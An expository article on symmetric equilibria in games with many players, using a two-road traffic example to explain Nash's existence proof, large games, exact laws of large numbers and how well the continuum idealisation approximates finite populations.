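# Symmetric equilibria in large economies: search, price dispersion and other market models

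## Games with many identical players

In game theory, a symmetric equilibrium is one in which players with the same options and payoffs all use the same strategy, and none of them could do better by switching to another. Economists use the idea to model large markets, where tracking thousands of shops or shoppers individually is impractical. They assume that the firms or people are identical, look for a strategy that is best for each of them when all the others use it, and use that strategy to predict the outcome for the whole market.

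The strategy that all players share is often random. In *Pricing and matching with frictions*, Burdett, Shi and Wright (2001) study buyers who each want one unit of a good and choose among sellers with posted prices. In the symmetric equilibrium, similar sellers all post the same price and buyers pick a seller at random, so a seller may get more or fewer customers than it has units to sell. This is strange as a literal account of shopping, since people don't usually choose a shop at random.

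### The two-road example

Chen, Wu and Xu (2024), in *The equilibrium properties of obvious strategy profiles in games with many players*, use a traffic example that is small enough to solve by hand. Many identical drivers have to make the same trip, and each chooses between road a and road b, preferring the shorter travel time. The travel time on road a, say in hours, is twice the share of drivers on it, and the travel time on road b is equal to the share on it. If the drivers split evenly, road a takes 2 × 1/2 = 1 hour and road b takes 1/2 hour.

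The drivers are the players of this game and the two roads are their actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player; here it is minus the travel time. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the actions, such as "road a with probability 1/4, road b with probability 3/4". A pure strategy is a mixed strategy that puts probability 1 on one action, such as taking road a. Players compare strategies by their expected payoff, which is the average payoff weighted by the probabilities. The standard notion of stability comes from *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, in which each player's strategy gives that player the highest expected payoff available given the others' strategies.

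The easiest version to solve is the idealised one, which game theorists call a large game: there is a continuum of drivers, as many as there are points on a line, and each is too small to affect the totals. A driver who changes roads in a large game leaves both travel times exactly where they were. Write x for the share of drivers on road a, so that road a takes 2x and road b takes 1 − x. If road a were quicker, everyone on road b would want to move, and if road b were quicker, everyone on road a would. (Nor can either road be empty, since an empty road takes no time at all.) In equilibrium, then, the two roads take equally long:

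2x = 1 − x, and so x = 1/3.

One third of the drivers take road a, two thirds take road b, and the trip takes 2/3 of an hour on either road. The pair (1/3, 2/3) is the action distribution, the share of the population choosing each action.

The equation determines the share of drivers on each road, but not which drivers make up the third on road a. *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* proves more generally that, in large games where crowding makes an action less attractive, the total weight of players on each action and each player's payoff are the same at every equilibrium.

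The one-third split can also arise without sorting the drivers into two groups, if every driver takes road a with probability 1/3. By the law of large numbers, when very many people choose independently with the same probability, the share who choose an action is very close to that probability. One third of the traffic therefore uses road a, both roads take 2/3, and no driver can gain by doing anything else. Every driver uses the same strategy, so the equilibrium is symmetric.

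It works because the two roads take equally long. This is the indifference condition: every action that a player uses with positive probability must pay the same. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, derives it from the fact that the payoff to a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs to the actions in it. Suppose road a took 36 minutes and road b took 42. A driver who tossed a fair coin between them would average 39, and could cut that to 36 by dropping road b altogether. A mixture can only be a best choice if there is nothing in it worth dropping. (The full condition has a second half, which is that no unused action may pay more than the ones in use.)

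### Three hundred drivers

Real populations are finite. With 300 drivers, each one is 1/300 of the traffic and has to account for the effect of adding a car to the road they choose.

We first look for equilibria in pure strategies. If k drivers take road a, each of them spends 2k/300 of an hour on the trip. One who moved to road b would spend (300 − k + 1)/300, since that road would then carry one more car, so staying is at least as good when 3k is no more than 301. A driver on road b spends (300 − k)/300 and would spend 2(k + 1)/300 on road a, so staying is at least as good when 3k is at least 298. The only whole number that meets both conditions is k = 100. Every trip then takes 2/3 of an hour, exactly as in the large game, and a driver who switches loses 12 seconds by leaving road a or 24 seconds by leaving road b.

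So any assignment that puts exactly 100 of the 300 drivers on road a is a pure equilibrium, and no other assignment is. There are 300!/(100! × 200!), or about 4.16 × 10^81, ways to pick the 100. All of these equilibria are asymmetric, since identical drivers do different things. They have the same action distribution and travel time, and differ only in which drivers take each road. The same thing happens in market models. Cabral (1988), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in Symmetric Games with Many Players*, gives examples from models of entry into an industry, price dispersion (different prices for the same good in the same market) and costly information about prices. In each of these models, the only pure equilibria are often asymmetric, so there are many of them, which differ only in which players take each action.

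A symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies would need all 300 drivers on one road, and that falls apart at once. With everyone on road a the trip takes two hours, and a single driver who left for the empty road b would arrive in 12 seconds. With everyone on road b it takes one hour, against 24 seconds on road a. So a symmetric equilibrium has to be mixed. Let every driver take road a with probability p. From the point of view of any one driver, the other 299 put an average of 299p cars on road a and 299(1 − p) on road b, and the driver's own car comes on top of that. The indifference condition is

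2(1 + 299p)/300 = (1 + 299(1 − p))/300,

which gives p = 298/897, or about 0.332. The left side rises with p and the right side falls, so there is no other solution. The probability is a shade under one third because a driver's own car slows road a by twice as much as it slows road b, and the difference fades as the population grows.

The symmetric equilibrium is unique largely because of crowding. In *Binary Games with Many Players*, Menezes and Pitchford (2006) prove that if any number of players face the same two choices, and a player's payoff falls as more players make the same choice, there is a unique symmetric equilibrium, and it is mixed. When players gain by making the same choice, there can be several symmetric equilibria. In Osborne's example, two pedestrians walking towards each other pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. This game has three symmetric equilibria: both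 go left, both go right, or each chooses left or right with probability 1/2, in which case half of all encounters end in a collision.

Existence is much easier to guarantee than uniqueness. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one symmetric equilibrium. In the proof, each player starts with any mixed strategy and shifts some probability towards the actions whose payoffs currently exceed that player's average, with a bigger shift for a bigger advantage. Identical players who start with the same strategy make the same shift, so their strategies remain identical. A theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that a continuous rule of this sort leaves at least one common strategy unchanged. When every player uses that strategy, no action has a higher payoff than the average, so it is an equilibrium.

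The game with 300 drivers also has hybrid equilibria, in which some players always choose one option, some always choose the other, and the rest randomise. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, describe such equilibria for a similar game, in which each player decides whether to enter a market whose payoff falls as more players enter. In one hybrid equilibrium of the road game, 50 drivers always take road a, 100 always take road b, and the other 150 take road a with probability 148/447 (about 0.331). Those 150 are indifferent between the roads, and the other drivers slightly prefer the road they always take.

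### Why economists choose the symmetric equilibrium

Most economists pick the symmetric equilibrium and discard the rest, most obviously because they want a prediction. Norman (2016), in *Matching with Frictions and Entry with Poisson Distributed Buyers and Sellers*, writes that the literature on buyers who choose among posted prices restricts attention to common buyer strategies "to get predictive power". Without the restriction, buyers could sort themselves differently in response to different sets of prices, in effect rewarding some sellers and punishing others. Burdett and colleagues showed that a continuum of prices is then consistent with equilibrium, so the model does little to predict the price. The symmetric equilibrium is also more convenient, since one equation with one unknown probability replaces 300 separate decisions.

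Convenience alone doesn't justify choosing the symmetric equilibrium, and economists usually defend the choice by pointing to the difficulty of coordination. To reach a particular asymmetric equilibrium, 300 drivers have to settle which 100 of them take road a, and nothing in the description of the game distinguishes the drivers. Cabral grants that a few players might talk and agree, but points out that this gets hard when there are many. Osborne argues similarly about witnesses to a crime, each of whom wants the police to know but would rather someone else made the call. Osborne finds the symmetric equilibrium "more compelling" if the witnesses come from a homogeneous population and see no differences among themselves, but an asymmetric one may work well if they do see differences. For example, a norm that the oldest person present makes the call is stable.

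The choice of equilibrium also matters far more for the witnesses than for the drivers, because it determines whether we should expect someone always to call. On the roads, about 100 drivers take road a either way, and the symmetric equilibrium adds only a few seconds to the average trip, because independent choices seldom produce a split of exactly 100 and 200. With the witnesses, exactly one person calls in every pure equilibrium, so the police always find out. In the symmetric equilibrium, each of n witnesses calls with probability 1 − (c/v)^(1/(n−1)), where c is the cost of calling and v is the value of having the police informed, so sometimes nobody calls. If c is a tenth of v, the chance that nobody calls is 1 in 100 with two witnesses and about 1 in 13 with ten, and it climbs towards 1 in 10 as the group grows.

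The coordination argument is also weaker than it looks. It explains why 300 strangers are unlikely to agree on one particular assignment out of 10^81, but not how they all come to use the probability 298/897. The drivers also don't need to agree on a particular one, since any of the 10^81 will do, and they might gradually settle into one after enough mornings of driving. Duffy and Hopkins similarly write that the symmetric equilibrium may well seem natural when identical players meet once, but that theories of learning suggest players who meet repeatedly will sort themselves into an asymmetric one.

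Whether the symmetric equilibrium describes real large markets is therefore still an open question, since real markets have finitely many participants, who differ from one another, remember the past and can change their habits. A separate question is whether the equilibrium gives any individual a reason to randomise. Osborne allows two readings of a mixed equilibrium. Each driver may choose afresh every morning with the equilibrium probabilities, or one third of the drivers may always take road a while the others never do. Anyone who meets the traffic faces the same odds in both cases. Because of the indifference condition, a driver in the large game who has taken road b every day for ten years has had exactly as good a commute as one who chose at random each morning.

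## Why one common strategy can stand for a whole population

The two-road game has a symmetric equilibrium both with 300 drivers and with a continuum of drivers. Each case follows from a general result, but the proofs are quite different. With finitely many players, a fixed-point theorem shows that a symmetric equilibrium exists. With a continuum, a few lines of algebra turn any equilibrium into a symmetric one, but the algebra depends on an assumption about averages that turned out to be hard to justify.

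### Nash's proof for finite games

The proof that Nash gave uses a rule for revising strategies. Suppose a player's current strategy has expected payoff p, and switching to action α would pay p(α) while everyone else carries on as before. Let g(α) be the gain from switching, p(α) − p, or zero if the switch would be a loss. The rule is

new probability of α = (old probability of α + g(α)) / (1 + the sum of all the gains).

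The division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Take the large version of the two-road game, to keep the numbers round, and let every driver start by tossing a fair coin. Road a then takes 1 hour, road b takes 1/2, and the average trip takes 3/4. Switching to road b for certain would gain 1/4, so the new probability of road b is (1/2 + 1/4)/(1 + 1/4) = 0.6. Another round brings it to about 0.63, and it creeps up towards 2/3. (In other games the rule may never settle down. The proof doesn't need it to.)

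The proof requires that the rule leave a list of strategies unchanged only if the list is an equilibrium. Every mixture contains at least one action that pays no more than the mixture's average. The gain from switching to that action is zero, so the rule only divides its probability by 1 plus the sum of the gains. If the probability hasn't changed, the sum must be zero, so the player gains nothing from any switch.

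Identical players who start with the same strategy still share one after adjusting, so Brouwer's theorem can be applied to symmetric lists alone. At least one symmetric list exists, because everyone could play all their actions with equal probability, and the average of two symmetric lists is also symmetric. The theorem guarantees a symmetric list that the adjustment leaves unchanged, and this list is an equilibrium.

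Nash's definition of symmetry is stricter than the one economists normally use. It requires an equilibrium to stay the same under any relabelling of players and actions that leaves the game the same, including swaps of the actions alone. In the game of the two pedestrians, swapping "left" and "right" leaves the game the same but turns "both keep left" into "both keep right", so only the coin toss is symmetric in Nash's sense. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium that is symmetric even in this strict sense, though market models don't need symmetry this strict.

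Nash's theorem does need finitely many actions, or something close to that. *Symmetric games with only asymmetric equilibria* (2023) contains symmetric two-player games that have equilibria but no symmetric ones, even in mixed strategies. Payoffs in these games are continuous, but the action sets are not compact (a compact set of numbers is bounded and includes its end points). An example by Fey from 2012 has a compact action set but payoffs that jump. This matters for pricing models, where a shop can choose any price in a range and may lose many customers at once when a rival undercuts it by a penny. Economists can't just cite Nash for such a model, so they usually construct the symmetric equilibrium explicitly.

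### Large games, defined

The formal definition of a large game has two parts. The first is a set of players with a measure that gives the size of each group of players. The whole population has size 1, and any group of positive size contains a smaller group of positive size. This last property, called atomlessness, implies that a single player has size zero. The usual choice is the interval from 0 to 1, with length as the measure of size.

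The second part is a payoff function u(a, τ) for each player, where a is the player's own action and τ is the action distribution. A player's payoff therefore depends on how many others choose each action, but not on which ones do. Payoff functions may differ between players, but each must be continuous in a and τ.

A strategy profile assigns a mixed strategy to every player. *The equilibrium properties of direct strategy profiles in games with many players* (Chen, Wu and Xu, 2025), a later version of the paper with the two-road example, defines a profile's action distribution as the average of these mixed strategies over the population. If half of the drivers take road a for certain and the other half take it with probability 1/2, road a's share is 3/4. The profile is an equilibrium if almost every player's strategy (all but a group of total size zero) is a best reply to this distribution.

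Not every game with many identical players has a large version in this sense. The game between witnesses to a crime, for example, does not. With a million witnesses, one telephone call changes everybody's payoff but changes the share of callers by only a millionth, so payoffs are not a continuous function of the shares, and a single player isn't negligible. What follows applies to traffic and to markets in which no single participant matters much.

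### The argument for identical players

Suppose all players have the same payoff function u and the game has an equilibrium, possibly an asymmetric one. Let τ be its action distribution, and let M be the highest payoff that any action yields against τ. Almost every player is playing a best reply, so every action that a positive share of the population takes yields exactly M.

Now let every player drop whatever they were doing and play τ itself as a mixed strategy. If a third of the population used to take road a, each player now takes it with probability 1/3. The average of these strategies over the population is τ, because the average of a constant is that constant. Each action therefore pays what it paid before. A player who mixes in the proportions τ gets

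Σ τ(a) u(a, τ) = M,

since every action with positive weight in the sum pays M. No strategy pays more than M, so nobody can gain by changing, and the new profile is a symmetric equilibrium with the same action distribution as the old one. (With infinitely many actions the sum becomes an integral.)

Conversely, if a common strategy is a symmetric equilibrium, then its probabilities, read as population shares, form an equilibrium distribution. For identical players in a large game, finding a symmetric equilibrium is therefore the same problem as finding a stable division of the population.

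With 300 drivers the first step fails, because a driver's own car is part of the traffic.

The argument does not require people to avoid crowds. Suppose they prefer whichever of two nightclubs is fuller. An even split is an equilibrium of the large game because neither club is fuller, so everyone tossing a coin is also an equilibrium. In both cases, a slight tilt towards one club would bring everybody there. Replacing the split with a common strategy therefore preserves the equilibrium but does not make it more plausible.

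### Players of several types

If players differ, having everyone copy the population's overall mix of choices is no longer enough for an equilibrium. Suppose half of the vehicles in the two-road game are lorries, which need an extra half hour on the narrow road a. In equilibrium one third of all traffic still uses road a, and a car takes 2/3 of an hour on either road. All the lorries take road b. Since cars are only half of the traffic, two thirds of them must take road a to make up that third. If every vehicle took road a with probability 1/3, the share of traffic on each road would be the same, but each lorry on road a would take half an hour longer than it would on road b.

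The remedy is for all players of the same type to use the same strategy. Each car takes road a with probability 2/3, and each lorry takes road b with certainty. Chen and colleagues state a general lemma that every equilibrium action distribution of a large game is also the action distribution of a symmetric equilibrium, in which players with the same payoff function use the same strategy.

The proof starts from the joint distribution of types and actions in the original equilibrium, which can be written as a table such as "car, road a: 1/3; car, road b: 1/6; lorry, road b: 1/2". Every player then adopts the distribution of actions within their type as a mixed strategy. This leaves the totals across types unchanged. Almost every action that a type uses was already a best reply for that type, so a mixture of those actions is also a best reply. With finitely many types, calculating these distributions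 takes only arithmetic. With a continuum of types, each of size zero, the distribution within a type must be defined more carefully, and the proof relies on the disintegration theorem, a result about conditional probabilities.

The lemma follows from a theorem that Sun, Sun and Yu published in 2020. An earlier draft, *Type-Symmetric Randomized Equilibrium* (Sun, Sun and Yu, 2016), also shows that if the set of players is the ordinary interval from 0 to 1, only one symmetric equilibrium matches any given table of types and actions (ignoring groups of size zero). Economists who write down only such a table have therefore already fixed every individual's strategy, if they assume symmetry.

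The same holds for trade at market prices. Sun and colleagues adapt an economy from Kannai (1970) with two goods and a continuum of traders, in which trader i owns 1 + i units of each good. When both goods have the same price, trader i has two favourite affordable bundles: i + 3/4 units of the first good with i + 5/4 of the second, or the other way round. If everyone chose the first bundle, demand would average 1.25 units of the first good and 1.75 of the second per trader, but 1.5 units of each are available. If each trader chooses between the bundles by tossing a fair coin, demand averages 1.5 units of each good and both markets clear.

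### When nobody needs to randomise

The argument so far has assumed that an equilibrium exists. Schmeidler proved in 1973 that large games with finitely many actions have an equilibrium, and that it can be in pure strategies if payoffs depend on the other players only through a summary such as the average choice. *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* gives a short proof of the corresponding result for crowding games, which shows what the continuum of players contributes.

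Every driver makes a best reply to the same guess x of the share of drivers on road a. If x is below 1/3, road a looks quicker, so everyone takes it and the resulting share is 1. If x is above 1/3, the resulting share is 0. At exactly 1/3 the drivers are indifferent, and because an atomless population can split in any proportion, every share from 0 to 1 is possible, including 1/3 itself. In general, if best replies can produce two different distributions, they can also produce every distribution in between. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some guess is among its own possible results. A finite population can split only in certain proportions, which may not include the one required for the proof.

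Schmeidler's equilibrium is pure but seldom symmetric. The two-road game has no symmetric pure equilibrium, and neither does any other game in which identical players must divide between actions. Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2021), in *Robust perfect equilibrium in large games*, give an example with three roads, in which 5/6 of the drivers take a highway, 1/6 take a shortcut and nobody takes the third road. These drivers can still share a mixed strategy, in which each rolls a die, takes the shortcut on a one and otherwise takes the highway.

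Mas-Colell showed in 1984 that a symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies always exists if there are finitely many actions and only a negligible share of the population has any one payoff function. To see how differences in payoffs help, suppose the drivers enjoy the view from road a, and driver i values it at i/10 of an hour, with i spread evenly between 0 and 1. Driver i takes road a if 2x − i/10 is less than 1 − x. In equilibrium, the share of drivers on road a is x = 11/31, or about 0.355. Drivers with i above 20/31 take road a and the others take road b. The equilibrium is symmetric because no two drivers with the same payoffs act differently, and only the driver exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between the roads.

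Mas-Colell's other theorem in the same paper, on the existence of equilibrium, works directly with the table of types and actions instead of individual players. Mas-Colell regarded a fixed list of players as "a sort of straightjacket", as quoted in *Large Distributional Games with Traits* by Khan, Rath and colleagues. In an equilibrium table, everybody's action is a best reply to the distribution of actions in the table. Carmona's *On a Theorem by Mas-Colell* (2005) states that such a table exists whenever payoffs are continuous and the action set is compact, even if it is infinite. Together with the symmetrisation lemma, this means that every large game of this kind has a symmetric equilibrium, though possibly a mixed one.

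### Where pure equilibria fail

With infinitely many actions, pure equilibria are less dependable. In an example from Sun and colleagues, players and actions are both the numbers from 0 to 1, and player i has exactly two favourite actions, 0 and i, whatever the others do. In one equilibrium distribution, half the population chooses 0 and the other half is spread evenly over the whole interval. The population can easily reach this distribution if everyone randomises, with each player i tossing a coin to choose between 0 and i.

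No assignment of fixed actions can produce that distribution. Let C be the group of players who choose their own number. For the chosen numbers to spread evenly, C must contain half of the players in every stretch of the interval. But a set that takes up half of every stretch also takes up half of every measurable set (one with a well-defined size), including C itself. C would then be half its own size, so its size would have to be zero, not the required 1/2.

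This game has other pure equilibria, such as everyone choosing 0. Rath, Sun and Yamashige (1995), in *The nonexistence of symmetric equilibria in anonymous games with compact action spaces*, found a more complicated game, with actions from −1 to 1, that has no pure equilibrium. It still has an equilibrium table, and therefore a symmetric equilibrium in mixed strategies. Khan, Rath and Sun (1994), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games with a Continuum of Players*, gave further counterexamples and settled questions that had been open since Schmeidler's paper. A pure equilibrium is guaranteed to exist when the actions can be listed one by one, even in an endless list, but not when they form a continuum.

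Part of the trouble comes from modeling the population as an interval. Khan and Sun (1996), in *Non-Atomic Games on Loeb Spaces*, recovered pure equilibria by using a different space of players, constructed with nonstandard analysis. He and Sun (2018), in *The Necessity of Nowhere Equivalence*, found the exact condition, which is that every group of players must contain subgroups that one cannot identify from payoffs alone. Otherwise there may be no way to make players with the same payoffs act differently, which some equilibria require.

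This should probably not worry economists who study markets much. Carmona proves that if there are finitely or countably many types of player, any equilibrium distribution can be produced by assigning each player a fixed action, even when actions form a continuum. A model with identical firms has only one type, so the result applies. Suppose its equilibrium prices are spread evenly between £1 and £2. If the firms are indexed from 0 to 1 and firm i charges £(1 + i), each firm has a fixed price, and the distribution is the same as if every firm drew its price at random from that range.

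### Averaging over a continuum of coin tosses

That last phrase, "would result from", obscures the difficulty with averages. The proof for identical players used the average of their mixed strategies, which is a matter of definition. It didn't show that if each driver in a continuum chooses at random, taking road a with probability 1/3, a third of them take it. The law of large numbers only puts the share close to a third when the number of drivers is large but finite. Economists often extend this to the continuum and assume the share is exactly a third.

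On the ordinary interval this can't be quite right, for the same reason that ruled out the fixed actions above. Let C now be the set of drivers whose random choice was road a. Every stretch of the interval contains a continuum of independent drivers, so C ought to fill a third of every stretch. It would then have to fill a third of itself, which would make its size zero rather than a third. The realised set of drivers on road a therefore generally has no well-defined size, so the share of traffic on that road is undefined, as are any payoffs that depend on it.

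Kenneth Judd showed in 1985 that the standard mathematical model of a continuum of independent draws assigns no probability, not even zero, to the event that the realised average exists and equals the expected one. The model can be extended so that this event has probability 1, but other extensions, equally consistent with the original model, give it a different probability. Independence alone therefore doesn't imply the law of large numbers here, and an economist who invokes the law is adding an assumption. Even an extension that gives the event probability 1 can't make the law hold for every subinterval of the continuum at once.

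Yeneng Sun's repair, published in 2006, changes the space of players. A small version of the idea appears in Sun and colleagues. Take the ordinary interval and add one new set B to the groups that have a size, chosen so that B makes up exactly half of every ordinary group. B is not an ordinary group itself, so the argument that it must be half of itself no longer applies. In the game where player i likes the actions 0 and i, the members of B can now choose their own number and everyone else can choose 0, which gives the distribution that was out of reach before. (The price is that the table no longer determines a unique symmetric equilibrium, since this profile and the coin toss both fit it.)

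Sun's construction adds enough such sets to allow the whole population to make independent random choices. It extends the joint space of players and chance outcomes so that averaging over players and then outcomes gives the same answer as averaging in the reverse order. An exact law of large numbers then holds, which means that, with probability 1, the share of players who take each action equals the average of the probabilities with which they choose it. Sun and Zhang showed in 2009 that the players can still be the points of the interval from 0 to 1 if more groups of them are counted as having a size.

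Sun and colleagues also show that, in this repaired framework, a profile of independent mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when almost every outcome of the randomising is a pure equilibrium. So in such an equilibrium, almost no driver has ex post regret, a wish to have chosen differently after seeing what the others did. In a small game, players often do have such regret. If two pedestrians choose at random which way to step and collide, either one would have done better to step the other way.

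Few applied models need this machinery, because they can avoid the random draws. One way is to define the action distribution as the average of the strategies, as Chen, Wu and Xu do. Another is to treat the mixed strategy as a set of proportions from the start. In *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, each "representative player" stands for many identical people, and the mixed strategy gives the share of them taking each action. Using Mas-Colell's tables also avoids the draws. These definitions are enough to calculate prices or traffic, where only the shares matter, but they assume that individual randomising produces those shares.

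Models in which people choose among many small sellers or employers need something more, because a share of the population doesn't tell you how many people turn up at one door. Peters, in *Large Games*, a set of lecture notes on directed search, where workers see the posted wages before they apply, goes back to a finite market for this. There are n workers and m firms that offer the same wage, and each worker applies to one firm at random. A firm with several applicants hires one of them by lot. An applicant then gets the job with probability

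(1 − (1 − 1/m)^n) / (n/m).

As both numbers grow with the ratio k = n/m fixed, this tends to (1 − e^(−k))/k. Peters uses the limit as the payoff formula in the large game. It depends only on the ratio of workers to firms, so there is no need to specify how each worker in a continuum is assigned to one of a continuum of firms. The number of applicants at any single firm remains random however large the market becomes, even when an exact law of large numbers holds for the population.

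## How well the idealised population describes a large finite one

In the symmetric equilibrium of the large two-road game, every driver takes road a with probability 1/3. If a finite number of drivers use that probability, they are not quite in equilibrium, because each car now adds to the traffic. The error is small, and we can calculate it exactly for this game.

### Using one third with n drivers

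Take any one of n drivers. The other n − 1 put an average of (n − 1)/3 cars on road a and 2(n − 1)/3 on road b. With the driver's own car added, the expected travel times in hours are

road a: 2(1 + (n − 1)/3)/n = (2n + 4)/(3n)

road b: (1 + 2(n − 1)/3)/n = (2n + 1)/(3n).

Road b is quicker by 1/n of an hour. A driver who takes road a with probability 1/3 expects to spend (2n + 2)/(3n) hours on the trip. Chen and colleagues point out that this driver would therefore save 1/(3n) of an hour by always taking road b, which is 4 seconds when there are 300 drivers.

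To remove even this incentive, the common probability p has to make the two roads equally quick. Solving 2(1 + (n − 1)p) = 1 + (n − 1)(1 − p) gives

p = (n − 2)/(3(n − 1)),

which falls short of one third by 1/(3(n − 1)). For 300 drivers it is the 298/897 found earlier. With only two drivers it is zero, so both take road b, and the large game is a poor guide. A driver also has to know n to work out the exact probability, whereas anybody can use one third without counting the cars.

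The 4 seconds are an average over all possible splits, and any one morning can be much worse. If 300 drivers each take road a with probability 1/3, the number on road a has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √(300 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 8.2. On about 19 mornings in 20, the number is between 84 and 116, or 28% to 39% of drivers. The only split that is a pure equilibrium, with exactly 100 drivers on road a, occurs on about one morning in 20.

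With 116 cars on road a, the trip takes 46 minutes on road a and 37 on road b. A driver on road a who could go back and switch would save more than nine minutes. As the population n grows, this ex post regret shrinks more slowly than the incentive to abandon the common strategy beforehand. The difference between the two travel times has a standard deviation of √2/√n hours, which halves when the population quadruples, while the saving from abandoning the strategy beforehand, 1/(3n), falls to a quarter.

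| Drivers | Exact equilibrium probability of road a | Expected saving from abandoning 1/3 | Typical difference between the roads on one morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.296 | 2 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 300 | 0.3322 | 4 seconds | 4.9 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.33330 | 0.12 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 0.333333 | about 1 millisecond | 5 seconds |

The large game is therefore a good guide to which strategy to use when there are a few hundred drivers, but it describes each morning's traffic well only when there are many thousands.

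### Cabral's theorem

Cabral proved that the same thing happens in a whole class of games. Each player chooses between two actions, call them 0 and 1, and payoffs depend only on the share of players who choose each. As more players choose 1, the payoff to action 1 falls and the payoff to action 0 rises, both continuously. The theorem considers ever larger versions of such a game and supposes that in every version the pure equilibria put the same fraction x* of the players on action 1. (The road game satisfies this with x* = 1/3 whenever n is a multiple of three.)

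Each version then has a symmetric equilibrium in which everyone chooses 1 with some probability p. As the number of players grows, both p and the share who actually choose 1 approach x*, and the probability that anyone could gain much by switching, given the realised choices, tends to 0.

The proof begins with the indifference condition. If everybody raises p, each player expects more of the others to choose action 1, so the expected payoff of action 1 falls and that of action 0 rises. Both payoffs change continuously and are equal at exactly one value of p, which is the symmetric equilibrium.

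By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity is within r standard deviations of its mean with probability at least 1 − 1/r². The share of n players who choose 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most 1/(2√n). Cabral lets r grow with n, but more slowly than √n. If r is the fourth root of n, for example, the share is within 1/(2n^(1/4)) of p with probability at least 1 − 1/√n. As n grows, the band around p narrows and the chance of landing outside it goes to zero. For 10,000 players, this guarantees a share within 5 percentage points of p at least 99% of the time. The guarantee is very loose (in the roads example, a band of 1.4 points would be wide enough), but it is sufficient for the proof.

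We still need to show that p is near x*. When n is large, the share hardly varies, so equal expected payoffs imply that the two actions have almost equal payoffs when the share is p. Their payoffs are also almost equal at x*, because in the pure equilibrium neither group gains by switching and one player's switch barely changes the share. The difference between the two payoffs always falls as the share rises, so p and x* must be close. At any share near x* the difference is small, and so is any player's regret.

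Cabral also remarks that mixed and pure equilibria give the same payoffs when there are many players. In the road example, the expected trip in the symmetric equilibrium takes 2(n + 1)/(3n) hours. With 300 drivers, this is 8 seconds longer than in the pure equilibria.

*Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to networks with any number of roads and to vehicles of different sizes with different destinations. If the number of vehicles grows, each vehicle's weight shrinks to zero and total demand approaches a fixed level, the traffic on every road converges to an equilibrium of the large game. This holds for every sequence of equilibria, including hybrid ones, in which only some drivers randomise.

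They also describe a large population in which the randomness never disappears. Suppose each car keeps its full weight, but each of n potential drivers is on the road in a short interval with probability only d/n. As n grows, the distribution of the number of cars approaches a Poisson distribution with mean d. If 20 cars are expected and each driver chooses between two identical roads by tossing a coin, each road gets 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. Counts from a road in Dublin, taken in ten-minute intervals on Thursday mornings over two years, roughly follow a Poisson distribution. As with the number of applicants at a single firm, the randomness remains because only a few people are in one place at a time.

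### Players who differ

Cabral assumes identical players, while Chen and colleagues allow many payoff functions and any finite number of actions. They give each player in a finite game the strategy that a player with the same payoffs would use in a symmetric equilibrium of the large game, and call the result the "obvious" strategy profile. The drivers who all use one third are an example.

Their results concern approximate equilibria, which are strategy profiles where all but a small share of the players can gain at most a small amount by changing strategy. As the finite games grow and come to resemble the large one, the obvious profile is an approximate equilibrium with an error that shrinks to zero. This theorem applies before anyone has randomised and corresponds to the 4 seconds. A companion theorem shows that, with a probability that tends to 1, the pure choices that result from randomising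 also form an approximate equilibrium, and its error also shrinks to zero. This corresponds to the minutes of regret in the table. In both theorems the action distribution converges to that of the large game.

Both theorems need a continuity condition, which requires players with nearly the same payoffs to use nearly the same strategy. Chen and colleagues show why with an example in which players labelled by rational numbers behave differently from those labelled by irrational numbers. To restate it with roads, suppose the drivers are the numbers from 0 to 1, and driver i receives a fixed bonus of i whichever road they take. The bonus affects nobody's decision, but it gives every driver a different payoff function, so a symmetric equilibrium can assign each of them a different strategy.

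Let drivers with an irrational number take road a with probability 1/3, and let drivers with a rational number, such as 1/2 or 3/7, always take road a. The rational numbers can be listed one by one, so those drivers have a total size of zero. Road a still carries a third of the traffic, both roads take equally long, and everybody is making a best reply. Now form a finite game from the n drivers numbered 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. As n grows, their bonuses spread evenly over the interval, just as in the large game, but all their numbers are rational. They therefore all take road a and spend two hours on it, although any one of them could switch to the other road, which is empty.

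The condition rules this out, because there are drivers who seldom take road a arbitrarily close to every driver who always takes it. A single jump does not cause the problem. In the earlier example with the scenic road, drivers above a cutoff took road a and the rest took road b, but only a few drivers in any finite sample are near the cutoff. The condition always holds when there are finitely many payoff functions, so the problem cannot arise in models with identical firms or a few types of buyer.

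Carmona (2003), in *Nash and Limit Equilibria of Games with a Continuum of Players*, deals with such cases by changing the strategies of a group of size zero. If there is a bound on how sharply payoffs can respond to actions and shares, this change can make any pure equilibrium of a large game an approximate equilibrium in every sequence of finite games that approaches the large one. In the roads example, the analogous change is for the rational drivers to use one third like everybody else.

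Approximate equilibrium in this sense lets a small share of players make large mistakes. This hardly affects market averages, but it may matter to those players. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026) studies the equivalent question for mean field games, where many players interact through the distribution of their states or actions, often over time. Standard results for these games bound only the average gain from deviating, typically by an amount of order 1/√n. (In the road example the amount is smaller, 1/(3n), because travel times are proportional to traffic, so the effects of busy and quiet mornings cancel out.) Djete and Touzi prove bounds that hold for all players at once under a strong smoothness condition. Under a weaker one, their bounds exclude players with extreme starting positions.

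### Drivers who hear the traffic report

So far we have assumed that everyone chooses at the same time, without knowing what the others choose. Real drivers set off at different times, listen to the radio and sometimes turn round. Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, proved that such differences have little effect in many large games. The equilibria of the simultaneous game survive if players move in sequence, see some of the earlier choices, revise their own, make commitments or talk to each other.

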